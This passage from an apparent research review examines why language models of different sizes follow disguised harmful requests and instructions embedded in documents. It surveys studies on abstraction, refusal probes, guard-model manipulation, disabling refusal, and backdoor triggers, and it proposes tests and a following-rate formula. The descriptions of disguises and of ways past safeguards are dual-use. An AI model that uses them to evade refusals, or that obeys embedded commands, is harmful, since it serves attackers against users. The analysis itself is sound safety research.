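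This evidence is weaker because a larger model, rather than any of the four models, wrote the assistant's answers. The 810-million-parameter model might never have produced such a fluent objection to being shut down, and may have been able to use only shared phrases to predict one. The likelihood analysis of DistractionIF had a similar problem. A fairer comparison would also trace each model's own answers.

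#### Later tests of the trend

A different way of estimating influence gave the same result for small models. *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (2025) reused a prompt and answer from Grosse and colleagues, scored 400 training passages, and found that the most influential were those that shared many tokens with the answer.

*Under the Influence* (2026) adds partial support from grammar. The researchers trained GPT-2 models on up to 5.6 billion tokens and looked for the training sentences that most influenced how the models handled particular grammatical rules. For the rule about which noun a word like "herself" can refer to, they found more sentences with related structures as they scaled up. They expect less change for rules that simple word patterns can capture. However, they trained with a single seed, and influence scores are known to vary with the randomness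 of training.

The list of top passages for a model could also depend on the method used to rank them. Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, compared 12 ways of ranking training texts by influence, using seven fine-tuned models. Some methods used gradients, as Grosse and colleagues did, and others counted shared words. Rankings from different types of method agreed little.

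Schoenegger and Roth's results also provide weak evidence against the size trend. If larger models draw less on shared words, gradient-based rankings should agree less with word-overlap rankings as models grow, but they found that agreement between types of method was consistent across model sizes. The evidence is weak because the agreement was low to begin with, and because they compared rankings of fine-tuning data, whereas Grosse and colleagues studied pretraining.

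Stronger counter-evidence comes from *Small-to-Large Generalization* (Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry, 2025), which trained models of 40 million to 760 million parameters on ten different selections of data and measured their prediction errors on six sets of test texts. A selection that helped a 57-million-parameter model generally helped the 760-million-parameter model too, although the smaller model was trained with 175 times less computation. The match was worse for the very smallest models on two sets of factual questions. If small models learned only phrases and large ones learned themes, we might expect the best data for each to differ more.

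But these findings can both be true. The largest model that Khaddaj and colleagues trained was smaller than the smallest one that Grosse and colleagues examined, so their experiments could not have detected a change above 810 million parameters. Khaddaj and colleagues also varied whole data sources. A cookery site adds both the words and the themes of cookery to the training data, so it could help a model that learns either.

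### Carrying a rule over to new symbols

Suppose a model learns to turn "tok mip" into "mip tok" and "sul dar" into "dar sul". It may have memorised the pairs or learned to swap two words. Testing it on new words can distinguish the two, because memorised pairs wouldn't help it turn "ven lor" into "lor ven".

An, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Does Deep Learning Learn to Abstract?*, built a test on this idea. Their models had to translate sentences from one artificial language into another. The test has four steps:

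1. Train a model on task A.
2. Train it further on task B, which has the same grammar as A but different vocabulary. The training examples for B are too simple to teach the whole grammar.
3. Test it on harder sentences from B, and subtract the score of a model that trained only on B. The difference is the gain from A.
4. Repeat the procedure with task C in place of A. C has A's vocabulary but a different target grammar, so it controls for benefits of extra training that have nothing to do with the shared rules.

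They used T5, an early Google model, and GPT-2. The table gives the average percentage of translations that were exactly right.

| Model | B only | A, then B | C, then B |
|---|---|---|---|
| T5-Base | 18.7 | 71.9 | 16.0 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 8.0 | 47.9 | 8.1 |
| T5-Base without pretraining | 4.7 | 6.7 | 5.8 |
| GPT-2 Medium without pretraining | 5.1 | 6.8 | 4.7 |

The pretrained models gained about 53 and 40 points from task A and nothing from C, so they had learned something about the grammar that did not depend on the words. The models without pretraining gained almost nothing, though they also scored over 98% on new examples of task A. A high score is therefore poor evidence of abstraction if the test uses the same symbols as the training.

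Among pretrained models, larger versions of both T5 and GPT-2 gained more from A than smaller ones. This supports the abstraction claim better than the influence results do, because it compares models within the same family and the control task rules out some other explanations. But the models are old, and the gains were much smaller with natural sentences, where rules are looser. On BLEU, a 0-to-100 score for overlap with a reference translation, T5 gained 11.1 points and GPT-2 gained 4.6.

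The amount of training also mattered. T5 came within 10% of its best score on task A about 48,000 training steps before it did so on the transfer test. An and colleagues call this "memorize-then-abstract". If training had stopped at the earlier point, the model would have looked fully trained on task A but abstracted poorly.

Models may not always learn in that order. *Humans and transformer LMs* (2026) studied how a model learns to use English verbs and found the opposite, with abstraction coming first. The study tested a single architecture and notes that comparing models of different sizes could show whether parameter count has an effect.

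#### Rules without examples

In a study published in September 2026, Zimmerman and colleagues took the idea of new symbols further by testing models on invented languages, giving them only a description of each. The hardest task was a translation with about 17 constraints. The correct output was mostly numbers and punctuation, and it shared no characters with the prompt.

On that task, Qwen3 with its reasoning mode on had a median similarity to the correct translation of 0.65, where 1 is a perfect match. The median was 0.06 for GPT-4o and 0 for OLMo and Llama. All the models did better than random text on an easier translation that used letters, so unfamiliar symbols were probably part of the difficulty.

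Zimmerman and colleagues then looked for model features that correlated with performance across the tasks. Reasoning mode and fine-tuning each had a correlation of 0.71 with the overall score. Total parameter count had a correlation of −0.46, so larger models tended to do slightly worse.

Those correlations come from five data points, two of which are the same Qwen model in different modes. With so few points, even a correlation of 0.85 would not be statistically significant by the usual standard. The negative correlation for size also depends heavily on GPT-4o, whose parameter count of 1.8 trillion is a rumour. On one version of the overall score, the ability to use tools had a correlation of 0.89 only because Qwen and GPT-4o have it and the two weaker models don't. Zimmerman and colleagues call the analysis exploratory.

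The comparison between Qwen's two modes is more informative, because both have the same number of parameters. On the hardest translation, Qwen scored 0.37 with reasoning and 0.18 without it, on a scale that combines exact matches with near misses. So a small model with reasoning could plausibly beat a larger one without it. But reasoning may help a model keep track of 17 constraints without improving its ability to abstract.

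### Counting shared features

Researchers can also look for abstraction in a model's activations. Single neurons are hard to interpret. As Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts*, recount, earlier work found one that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Many researchers therefore use a sparse autoencoder, a small extra network that rebuilds each set of activations from a few entries in a long list of "features":

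x ≈ b + f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + …

Here x is the list of activations, b is a constant, each v is the direction of one feature, and each f is how active that feature is. For any one text, most of the f values are zero. A feature might be active for plural nouns or for sentences about the sea.

One measure of the overlap between two texts is the number of features active in both divided by the number active in at least one. If an English paragraph and its French translation each activate 100 features and share 60, the overlap is 60 / 140, or 43%. Unrelated paragraphs also share some features, so this figure means little until it is compared with their overlap.

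According to Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), Claude 3.5 Haiku shares more than twice the proportion of its features between languages as a smaller model does. The researchers compared paragraphs with their French and Chinese translations and used unrelated paragraphs as a baseline. The difference between the models was largest for languages with different scripts, such as English and Chinese, which have little shared spelling to rely on. This is good evidence that Haiku abstracts more than the smaller model, but a comparison of only two models can't show how much of the difference is due to size.

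*LLM Forensics* (2026) describes a similar difference for backdoors, hidden triggers that change a model's behaviour. It looked for features that reliably detected both of two triggers, one linked to French and the other to German. It found none in any of 10 layers of a model with 1 billion parameters, but found some in 13 of 27 layers of a model with 8 billion. But the count includes only features above a fixed accuracy threshold, so it would leave out any in the smaller model that fell just below it.

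Other studies found less of a trend. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026) measured feature overlap in Google's Gemma 3 models with 1, 12 and 27 billion parameters, using the same texts and the same type of autoencoder. At every size, texts with the same meaning shared far more features than random pairs did, and the overall pattern was similar. The paper tested whether this pattern held, so its conclusion could be compatible with a modest change in the amount of sharing. But a 1-billion-parameter model can clearly represent meaning across different forms.

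*Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar* (2026) compared the parts of models that make verbs agree with their subjects in different languages. In some model families, these parts became more similar across languages as models grew, while in others the similarity levelled off or hardly changed. Better accuracy in a language did not guarantee more similarity either.

#### Other reasons for a difference

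Longer training, like greater size, can make a model's features more abstract. *Crosscoding Through Time* (Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut, 2025) followed three models of about 1 billion parameters through pretraining. Early features often detected fragments of words, such as the "-ans" in "vans". Later ones detected broader categories, such as plural nouns for people, and features tied to one language gave way to more universal ones. A large model may therefore be more abstract than a small one just because it has seen more text. Comparisons within the Qwen3 family avoid this problem because its models share a single pretraining corpus.

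Model families also start from different levels of feature sharing. *Discovering Cross-Language Reasoning Invariance in LLMs with Geometry-Invariant Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found that Gemma already shared about 90% of its features across languages, while some other models shared far fewer. On inspection, some of the most widely shared features responded to the punctuation at the end of a sentence. A full stop looks the same in English and French, so a feature that detects it counts as shared without representing any meaning. Feature counts should therefore include a check of what the features respond to.

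A model may also contain shared features without using them. Brinkmann and colleagues tested this in two 8-billion-parameter models. They trained classifiers to detect grammatical properties, such as tense, from the models' activations, and found up to 50% overlap between the most important features in different languages. When they removed the shared features, the classifiers' accuracy fell to near chance, which shows that the classifiers needed them. The team also changed the grammar of translations by adjusting such features, which is better evidence that the models themselves use them.

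### A worked abstraction score

A simpler measure needs no autoencoder. Consider these sentences:

- A: "Sales rose after prices fell."
- B: "Once goods got cheaper, people bought more."
- C: "Prices fell after sales rose."

B has the same meaning as A but none of its words. C has exactly the same words as A but reverses the order of events. An abstraction score can be defined as

S = sim(A, B) − sim(A, C)

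where "sim" is the cosine similarity between a model's activations for two sentences. It is 1 if the activations point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. A higher S means that the model's activations depend more on meaning and less on vocabulary. In practice, one would average S over hundreds of such triples.

Raw scores can be misleading when models differ in width, which is the number of values in the residual stream for each token. Suppose two models gave these (invented) results:

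| | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| A and B, same meaning | 0.94 | 0.50 |
| A and C, same words | 0.98 | 0.60 |
| Unrelated sentences | 0.90 | 0.20 |
| Raw score S | −0.04 | −0.10 |
| Rescaled score | −0.40 | −0.125 |

The two models' raw scores are on different scales. Unrelated sentences have a similarity of 0.90 in the small model, which leaves a range of only 0.10 for differences between pairs, while the large model has a range of 0.80. Dividing S by 1 − b, where b is the similarity of unrelated sentences, puts the scores on the same scale. The small model's score becomes −0.04 / 0.10 = −0.40 and the large model's becomes −0.10 / 0.80 = −0.125. The small model is more abstract by the raw scores, but the large model is more abstract after this adjustment.

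A model's width affects how similar two lists of numbers are likely to be by chance. In a model of width d, the cosine similarity of two lists pointing in random directions averages 0, with a standard deviation of 1/√d. That is about 0.031 for a width of 1,024 and 0.016 for 4,096, so a similarity of 0.05 would be unremarkable in the narrower model but very unusual in the wider one.

A model's activations often share a large component whatever the text, which raises the similarity between any two of them. The size of that component varies between models, so the baseline has to come from unrelated sentences in the same model. Measures of overlap can also change with width. In *Everyone Was Right* (2026), a study of networks trained on an artificial language, two such measures fell as the hidden layer became wider.

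The choice of layer can also change the result. Grosse and colleagues found the most thematic influences in the middle layers, and Anthropic's researchers found the most language-independent features there. But the middle layers of a deep model differ from one another. *Emergent effects of scaling on the functional hierarchies within large language models* (2025) used classifiers to detect relations and analogies in the activations of an 80-layer Llama model. The signal peaked around layers 12 to 16, dropped sharply, and peaked again around layers 25 to 33. Comparing layer 14 of one model with layer 20 of another could therefore produce a false difference or hide a real one. Computing the score at every layer and comparing the whole curves is safer.

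A negative score doesn't prove that a model relies on words. A and C are both about sales and prices, so a model that captures their topic well should represent them similarly. The score is useful for comparing models on the same triples, but zero isn't a threshold that separates abstract models from the rest.

### Abstraction about harm and authority

These studies tested abstraction about grammar, translation, themes and invented rules, but the causal claim depends on two other abilities that none of them measured. The first, which matters for reworded requests, is treating two requests alike because both are harmful. The second, which matters for embedded instructions, is treating two commands alike because neither comes from someone entitled to give it. A model could do well on every test in this section and still lack both abilities, like the bookshop assistant that understood Welsh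 but refused only in English.

The abstraction score could be adapted to reworded requests, but the triples would have to be chosen carefully. In the bookshop, A could be "Who is the murderer?" and C could be "How do crime writers usually hide a murderer?", which the assistant may answer. B could ask about a different part of the ending, such as whether the will turns out to be a forgery, so that the main thing A and B have in common is that the assistant must not answer them. The question about next year's guest list would be a worse choice for B because it concerns the same character as A, so the two might produce similar activations just because the plot links them.

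For embedded instructions, A could be the line in the picnic email that tells the reader to reply to everyone. B would be a different command in another email, and C would be the same line as A but typed by the office worker, so A and C would have the same words but different source roles. Moving a sentence can by itself alter activations, so the test would also need an ordinary sentence, such as a remark about the weather, in the same places in the email and the office worker's message.

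## Turning the candidate explanations into testable predictions

Even if small models do abstract less about harm and authority, that may not be why they follow disguised instructions. At least six accounts could explain a difference between model sizes:

1. The surface-cue account: small models tie refusal to particular words and formats.
2. The weak-link account: small models recognise an instruction they should not follow, but recognition often fails to produce a refusal.
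3. The speaker account: small models judge who is giving an order by the style of the text.
4. The capacity account: small models have too little width to keep features apart, or too few layers to act on what they recognise.
5. The training account: small models simply get less safety training, or a different kind.
6. The over-reading account: the trend runs the other way, because larger models decode more disguises and read more text as commands.

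The surface-cue account is the usual form of the causal claim. Most of the other explanations could hold even if small and large models abstracted equally well. Several could be true at once, so a useful experiment is one where they predict different results.

### Refusing words instead of meanings

Safety training could easily teach a model to refuse prompts that contain particular words. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) explains that safety datasets often answer harmful prompts with the same stock refusal, so a model can learn to associate that refusal with words those prompts share.

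*Which Words a Model Fears* (2026) measures how much individual words affect refusal and reports that adding a single word to a request can make a model more willing to answer it.

The best evidence that small models depend more on such cues is still the guard-model study by Feng and colleagues, in which inserted refusals misled the smaller guard more often in all three families. With WildGuard, a fragment of the inserted sentence that expressed no refusal changed no verdicts, while a partial refusal changed the verdict on 4.63% of harmful answers and the full sentence on 21.35%. The guard was responding at least partly to the meaning of the sentence, which it should not have used to judge the answer, so a model can rely on a shortcut that doesn't depend on exact words.

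*Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) provides evidence against the surface-cue account in a preregistered test. The researchers compared harmful prompts with and without alarming trigger words, all from one public collection. A Qwen model refused every prompt in both groups. A second model refused 66% of the prompts with trigger words and 59% of those without, but only 12% of harmless prompts that contained trigger words. In a statistical model of the second model's refusals, real harm multiplied the odds of refusal by about 17, and trigger words by about 1.7. Both models were mostly reacting to harm. However, the prompts without trigger words were still plain requests, so this was a much milder test than disguising the requests as poems or stories.

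If the surface-cue account explains the effect of size, removing familiar words should reduce refusals more in small models than in large ones from the same family. An equal reduction at every size would count against it. The Qwen2.5 results from Yi and colleagues are already evidence against the account, because the gap between how often models followed plain requests and attacked ones grew from 26 percentage points at 0.5 billion parameters to 50 points at 3 billion. The account could still be correct if the smallest model often failed to understand the attacks.

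### Recognition without refusal

The weak-link account puts the failure later, between noticing a problem and acting on it. *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* (Weng, He and colleagues, 2026) studied these two steps in 18 base models with 1 to 27 billion parameters and in their post-trained versions. Each layer of these models has an attention part, which brings in information from other tokens, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron), which processes each token separately. The researchers trained linear probes on the output of each part to tell harmful prompts from harmless ones.

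To measure refusal, they worked out which words the model would favour if it had to answer from a given point in the residual stream. Their score is

RES = log Σ exp(z_r) − log Σ exp(z_c)

where z is the model's raw score for a possible next token, r runs over tokens typical of refusals, and c runs over tokens typical of compliance. This is the logarithm of the ratio between the two groups' total probabilities. If refusal tokens had a total probability of 60% and compliance tokens 20%, RES would be log 3, or about 1.1. The change in RES when a layer part adds its output to the stream shows how far that part pushes the model towards refusal.

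The probes could already detect harmful prompts in the base models, and post-training did not systematically improve this detection. But in all 18 pairs, it strengthened the MLPs' push towards refusal on harmful prompts relative to harmless ones. This suggests that post-training does more to teach models to refuse harmful prompts than to recognize them.

*Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) describes an extreme case, a 7-billion-parameter code model with only light safety training. A probe separated harmful from harmless requests with an AUROC of 1.00 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect), but the model rarely refused anything.

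The link also varies between models of similar size. When Weng and colleagues copied attention outputs from harmful prompts into the processing of harmless ones, refusals of the harmless prompts rose from 14 to 58 out of 100 in Gemma 4 12B but stayed at 29 in Qwen3.5-9B.

A weak link between recognizing harm and refusing can't explain every disguise, because some disguises hide the harm itself. *HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examined separate signals for harmfulness and refusal in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. One disguise left the harmfulness signal intact and suppressed refusal, another did the reverse, and a third suppressed both. Training that tied the two signals together cut the average rate of following disguised instructions to less than a quarter of its original level in this model and a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. But the training also included examples of explicit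 refusals, which may account for part of the improvement.

None of these results show that the link between recognizing harm and refusing is weaker in smaller models. If it is, probes should detect harm in reworded requests about equally well at every model size, but larger models should refuse a greater share of the requests in which probes detect harm. If probes fail on small models and succeed on large ones, the small models are more likely failing to recognize the harm.

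### Judging the speaker by style

The speaker account applies to embedded instructions, such as the line in the picnic email. If that line is phrased just as the office worker would phrase a request, a model that relies on style will treat it as a request.

Ye and colleagues found strong support for this mechanism. They measured how strongly a model's activations represented an embedded command as text from the user, then grouped 1,000 attempts by that measure. The model followed the command in 2% of attempts in the lowest group and 70% in the highest.

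These internal measurements cover only models with 20 to 120 billion parameters, so it is unknown whether small models rely on style more. A separate behavioural test offers a slight hint, since the agent built on gpt-oss-20b followed 26% of ordinary embedded instructions and no other model followed more than 2%. However, one model is too few to establish a trend, and its higher rate might have nothing to do with style.

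A direct test would put the same command in the same place with the same tag, written once in the style of a chat message and once in the style of the surrounding document. The speaker account predicts that changing the style will affect small models more than large ones. If it affects all sizes equally, style matters but does not explain the difference between sizes. It might also affect large models more, which would fit the DistractionIF results, where larger Qwen3 models were worse at ignoring stray notes. In that case, the account would be right about the mechanism but wrong that it affects small models more.

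### Too little width or depth

The capacity account has two parts, one about width and one about depth. The width argument depends on superposition, which *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines as a network representing more features than it has dimensions. A dimension here is one number in a list of activations.

Each feature has its own direction, but a space has room for only as many mutually perpendicular directions as it has dimensions. If there are more features than that, some of their directions must overlap. Reading off feature i then gives

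reading = f_i + Σ f_j cos θ_ij

where f is how active a feature is, θ_ij is the angle between features i and j, and the sum covers all the other features. (This assumes that every direction has length 1.) The sum is called interference.

For example, a network with one dimension could store two features, "harmful request" as +1 and "fiction" as −1. It can tell them apart by their sign as long as they rarely occur together. But a harmful request inside a story gives +1 − 1 = 0, the same as a text that is neither harmful nor fictional. If real models stored features this way, a fictional disguise could hide the harm.

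Width limits how many features a model can keep apart at once. Shi and colleagues explain that for a single linear readout to work for every combination of active features, the width must grow almost with the square of the number of active features. More elaborate methods can work with a width that grows roughly in proportion to that number. A disguised request probably activates more features than a plain one, because it contains a story or a poem as well as the request. Narrow models should therefore have more trouble with disguised requests than wide models do.

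Almost no evidence connects this theory to disguised instructions. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, found that changing the amount of superposition in toy models changed how easily tiny alterations to the input could fool them. Training toy models and ResNet18, an image classifier, to resist such alterations also changed their superposition. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) created superposition in controlled settings and concluded that it is sufficient, but not necessary, to make a network vulnerable. These experiments used small, calculated changes to inputs and did not compare how language models of different sizes respond to reworded requests.

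It also isn't clear that smaller language models are more crowded. Crowding depends on the ratio of features to dimensions, and a larger model has more dimensions but may also represent more features.

Superposition also makes linear probes harder to interpret. Shi and colleagues describe a case where two features share one dimension. As the features become rarer, a simple nonlinear readout can recover both almost perfectly, while any linear readout misses at least half of the variation in each. So even if a linear probe can't detect harmfulness in a small model, the model may still be able to use that information.

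According to the depth argument, a small model may recognise a problem with too few layers left to turn recognition into refusal. Weng and colleagues found that the final quarter of the layers contributed a median of 64% of the MLPs' push towards refusal after post-training, up from 23% before. But attention made harmful and harmless prompts easier to separate mainly in the early layers, which would normally leave plenty of layers to produce a refusal. Recognition could come later for disguised requests, particularly in small models, but that is a guess. Post-training also strengthened the push more consistently than it shifted it towards late layers. When base and post-trained models received identical inputs, the final quarter's share rose in only two of six pairs.

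The Qwen3 family can be used to separate the effect of depth from other differences. Its 0.6- and 1.7-billion-parameter models share one depth, its 4- and 8-billion-parameter models share another, and all four had the same kind of post-training. If depth is what matters, the rate of following disguised instructions should differ between the two pairs but hardly at all within them. A large difference within a pair would point to width or something else that grows with parameter count.

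### Less safety training, or a different kind

According to the training account, small models would refuse as well as large ones if developers trained them the same way. The clearest recent example of refusal rising with size comes from Carleo, Liguori and colleagues (2026), in *Willing but Unable*. They wanted examples of insecure code for training software that detects security flaws, so they asked three sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder to rewrite safe programs to include a specified flaw. They used 20 longer web applications and 50 short snippets, and ran each request three times. They then disabled refusal in each model and repeated the test to see what the models could do.

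| Model | Refused, longer programs | Refused, short snippets | Succeeded without refusal, longer programs | Succeeded without refusal, short snippets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 0 | 6.7 | 25.0 | 48.0 |
| 7 billion | 73.3 | 4.7 | 90.0 | 89.3 |
| 14 billion | 100 | 100 | 88.3 | 96.7 |

On the longer programs, refusal rose with model size, from 0% to 73% to 100%. On the short snippets, the 7-billion-parameter model refused no more often than the smallest one. Carleo and colleagues suggest that smaller models may get less safety training, but caution that results from a single model family can't establish this. The requests were also undisguised, so the study doesn't measure how easily a disguise misleads each model.

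The middle model's results are also relevant to the surface-cue account. It received the same kind of instruction in both sets, yet refused 73% of the requests about longer programs and 5% of those about short ones. The researchers tentatively suggest that longer programs look more like the harmful examples in the model's training. If so, its refusals depended on features of the code largely unrelated to the user's request. The largest model refused every request in the test, regardless of program length, so its results can't show what its refusals depend on.

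Training can matter even when models are about the same size. Among the guards with about 8 billion parameters that Feng and colleagues tested, one trained on more varied safe responses misjudged only 5.57% of harmful answers after refusals were inserted. That was about the same as its rate after neutral sentences were inserted, and about a third of GuardReasoner's rate with refusals. Weng and colleagues used identical inputs before and after post-training, and found that the MLPs' push towards refusal grew by 9.8 in Qwen2.5-7B but by only 0.4 in Qwen3.5-9B. These scores may not be on quite the same scale, but such a large gap is hard to attribute to a small difference in size.

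If this account is correct, models of different sizes should follow disguised instructions equally often when they have the same pretraining data and safety training. Smaller models might need more examples to learn the same thing, so researchers should first check that all the models refuse plain requests equally often.

### Larger models decode more and over-read

The over-reading account is based on evidence that larger models are often easier to mislead. It combines two mechanisms, one for each kind of disguise.

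Small models may resist harmful requests reworded as poems only because they can't decode them. Bisconti and colleagues also suggest that small models may refuse when a request looks unusual. Harmless requests written as poems could separate these explanations, since a model that can't decode them should give irrelevant answers, whereas a cautious one should refuse. If small models answer harmless poems as well as large ones do and still follow fewer harmful ones, neither explanation is correct.

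For embedded instructions, the proposed mechanism is that models read too much into a text. Su and colleagues inspected answers to DistractionIF and concluded that larger models tend to guess at a document's structure. These models treat one part as the real content and the stray notes as requests about how to improve it, while smaller models process the whole text as a single block. This explanation fits the falling pass rates, but Su and colleagues inferred it from the answers and did not test the mechanism.

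Su and colleagues found that step-by-step reasoning made the ordinary Qwen3 models, at sizes up to about 32 billion parameters, worse at ignoring the notes. It helped all three mixture-of-experts models, which had 30, 80 and 235 billion parameters in total. Reasoning therefore had opposite effects on two models of similar total size, the 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model and the ordinary 32-billion-parameter one. If greater ability to interpret text always led to more over-reading, reasoning should have hurt both. They acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of scale from that of architecture.

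Small size does not make over-reading unavoidable either. After Su and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on 2,000 practice cases, its pass rate rose from 54% to 66% when the task and text came in one message.

Suppose larger and smaller models are compared only on instructions that both can carry out when the user gives them openly. If the larger models no longer follow more of these instructions when they are embedded, that would be strong evidence against the over-reading account.

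### A simple model of following

A short formula can show how these accounts fit together. Suppose that a model has to pass through three steps before it declines a disguised instruction:

- d is the chance that it decodes the instruction.
- r is the chance that, having decoded the instruction, it recognises it as one not to follow.
- b is the chance that recognition blocks the action.

The model follows the instruction if it decodes it and then either fails to recognise the problem or recognises it but goes ahead anyway. So

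following rate = d[(1 − r) + r(1 − b)] = d(1 − rb)

If the surface-cue account is right, small models have a low r for reworded requests. Under the speaker account, they have a low r for embedded instructions, and under the weak-link account, they have a low b. Too little width would lower r, and too little depth would lower b. Under the training account, r and b depend more on training than on size. Under the over-reading account, d rises with size. For a stray note in a document, d is the chance that the model reads the note as an instruction.

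The table uses invented values for three models and two disguises, one easy to decode and one hard.

| | Small | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognition, r | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.85 |
| Blocking, b | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.95 |
| Decoding an easy disguise, d | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Following rate, easy disguise | 90% | 72% | 19% |
| Decoding a hard disguise, d | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.98 |
| Following rate, hard disguise | 27% | 58% | 19% |

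Larger models follow fewer instructions when the disguise is easy, but when it is hard, the medium model follows more than twice as many as the small one, even though it is better at both recognising and blocking them. Two teams that tested only the small and medium models could therefore correctly report opposite trends if they used different disguises.

In general, the larger of two models follows more instructions if

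d_L / d_S > (1 − r_S b_S) / (1 − r_L b_L)

where L stands for the larger model and S for the smaller. Between the small and medium models, decoding of the hard disguise improves by a factor of 2.7, which is more than the 1.25 on the right-hand side. Between the medium and large models, decoding improves by a factor of only 1.2, and the right-hand side is 3.7. Decoding can't rise above 100%, so once a model decodes nearly everything, any further improvement in recognition or blocking lowers the following rate.

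Testing each model on harmless text in the same disguise gives an estimate of d. Dividing the hard-disguise rates by d gives 90%, 72% and 19% again, which are the rates among instructions that each model understood. But behaviour alone can't separate r from b, so doing that requires evidence from inside the model. For example, the medium model would follow just as many instructions if r were 0.7 and b were 0.4, but its main problem would then be a weak link (b) rather than poor recognition (r).

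Asking what share of the difference is due to recognition also makes little sense, because the effect of better recognition depends on how well the model blocks. With the large model's recognition and its own blocking, the small model would follow 57.5% of instructions with the easy disguise instead of 90%, a drop of 32.5 percentage points. With the large model's blocking and its own recognition, it would follow 81%, a drop of 9 points. With both improvements, it would follow 19%. That is a drop of 71 points, far more than the 41.5 points from adding the two separate drops.

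#### Where the formula fails

The formula leaves out whether the model can do what the instruction asks. Even before the researchers disabled refusal, the smallest code model refused none of the requests about longer programs, but it succeeded in only 32% of them. Multiplying the formula by e, the chance that the model can carry out the task, would fix this. The formula would also need another term for models that refuse anything unusual, whether or not it is harmful.

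The example assumes that r is the same for both disguises. Mismatched generalisation could make r much lower for the hard disguise. If the large model's r fell to 0.3 there, its following rate would be 70% instead of 19%. The rate would then keep rising with model size, from 27% to 58% to 70%.

The formula assumes a fixed order of steps, so it also can't describe a model that starts to comply, recognises the harm and then stops. Chua and colleagues found that models sometimes showed no sign of recognising a harmful request before answering, but did register the harm while writing the answer.

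Averaging d and rb across different kinds of request can also give a misleading prediction. Suppose half the requests in a test are easy to decode, with d = 1 and rb = 0.9, and the other half are obscure, with d = 0.2 and rb = 0.1. The model follows 10% of the easy requests and 18% of the obscure ones, or 14% overall, but putting the average values (0.6 and 0.5) into the formula gives 30%. Researchers should therefore estimate the terms separately for each kind of request.

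The formula's biggest weakness is that it has three adjustable values for each model, so it can reproduce any trend with model size. Researchers can test it properly only if they estimate d, r and b from separate experiments and then use those estimates to predict following rates they have not yet measured.

### What each account predicts

Probes can show whether a model's activations contain information, such as whether a request is harmful, and editing the activations can show whether the model uses that information. For example, *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) reports that adding one direction to a model's activations makes it refuse harmless requests. Training a model to improve one ability shows whether the improvement changes its behaviour.

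No single result in the table would settle the question. For instance, varied training examples might help under several accounts. The surface-cue and weak-link accounts differ most clearly in their predictions about probes and edits. Unless otherwise noted, the predictions compare small models with larger ones from the same family.

| Account | Probes | Edits to activations | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
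| Surface cues | A probe trained on plain harmful requests fails on reworded ones, more so in small models | Copying in the recognition signal from the plain request restores refusal | Varied wordings help; more examples in the same wording do not |
| Weak link | The probe works on reworded requests at every size | Copying in the recognition signal does little; strengthening the refusal signal works | Tying recognition to refusal helps, even if probe scores stay the same |
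| Speaker | Small models' activations represent user-like text as coming from the user, whatever its tag | Making a command register as data stops the model from following it | Examples in which only the tag, never the style, shows who is speaking help most |
| Capacity | Recognition is weaker when many features are active (width), or appears in later layers (depth) | Removing interfering features, or adding the recognition signal in earlier layers, restores refusal | Identical training leaves a gap that follows width or depth |
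| Training | Base models of all sizes recognise harm about equally well; differences in refusal signals appear after post-training | Copying in refusal signals from a better-trained model of the same size restores refusal | Identical training closes the gap |
| Over-reading | Larger models represent the hidden instruction more clearly | Weakening that representation makes large models follow less, and also understand less harmless text in the same disguise | Practice at ignoring embedded commands helps large models most |

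## Probing whether a model recognises harmful intent in different wording

A model that follows a reworded harmful request may have missed the harm, or recognised it and answered anyway. The answer looks the same in both cases, so researchers look for signs of recognition in the model's activations, usually with a linear probe. They have found such signs for plainly worded requests, even in models with half a billion parameters. The evidence for reworded requests is much weaker, partly because many probes learn the wording of their training examples instead of the harm.

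### Building the test

The test needs four kinds of request. For the bookshop assistant, "harmful" just means that the request asks for the novel's ending.

| | Plain | Reworded |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Who is the murderer? | Which house guest should the host leave off next year's invitation list? |
| Harmless | How long is the novel? | Will the novel last me a train ride to Edinburgh? |

Without the harmless reworded requests, a probe that flags anything indirect would seem to recognise harm. With all four kinds, the procedure is:

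1. Run every request through the model and record the residual stream at each layer, always at the same position, such as the last token of the request.
2. Fit a probe on the plain requests only, keeping some of them aside to choose the layer.
3. Apply the probe, unchanged, to the reworded requests and compute its AUROC. This is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful request scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one.
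4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with a classifier that sees only the text. If the probe does better, the model has probably computed something beyond vocabulary.

A linear probe gives activations x the score w · x + b, where training sets the weights w and the constant b. A simpler method uses the difference between the two class averages:

v = (μ_harmful − μ_harmless) / ‖μ_harmful − μ_harmless‖

Each μ is the average activation for one class, and dividing by the length of the difference gives v a length of 1. A request's score is v · x, the projection of its activation x onto v. If harmful requests averaged (5, 2) and harmless ones (1, 2) in a model with only two numbers per token, v would be (1, 0), and only the first number would affect the score.

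### Telling the two failures apart

To classify individual requests, researchers also need a cut-off, such as a score that few plain harmless requests exceed. Each reworded harmful request then falls into one of four groups.

| | Model refuses | Model follows |
|---|---|---|
| Probe flags it | Recognised and acted on | Recognised but not acted on |
| Probe does not flag it | Refused for another reason, or the probe missed the signal | Not recognised, or the probe missed the signal |

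Probing can separate how often a model recognises harmful intent (r) from how often it then blocks the request (b). The rate at which the model follows disguised instructions can't separate the two on its own. The invented medium-sized model would refuse 28 of every 100 requests it decoded if r was 0.4 and b was 0.7, and also if r was 0.7 and b was 0.4. A perfect probe would flag 40 of those 100 requests in the first case and 70 in the second.

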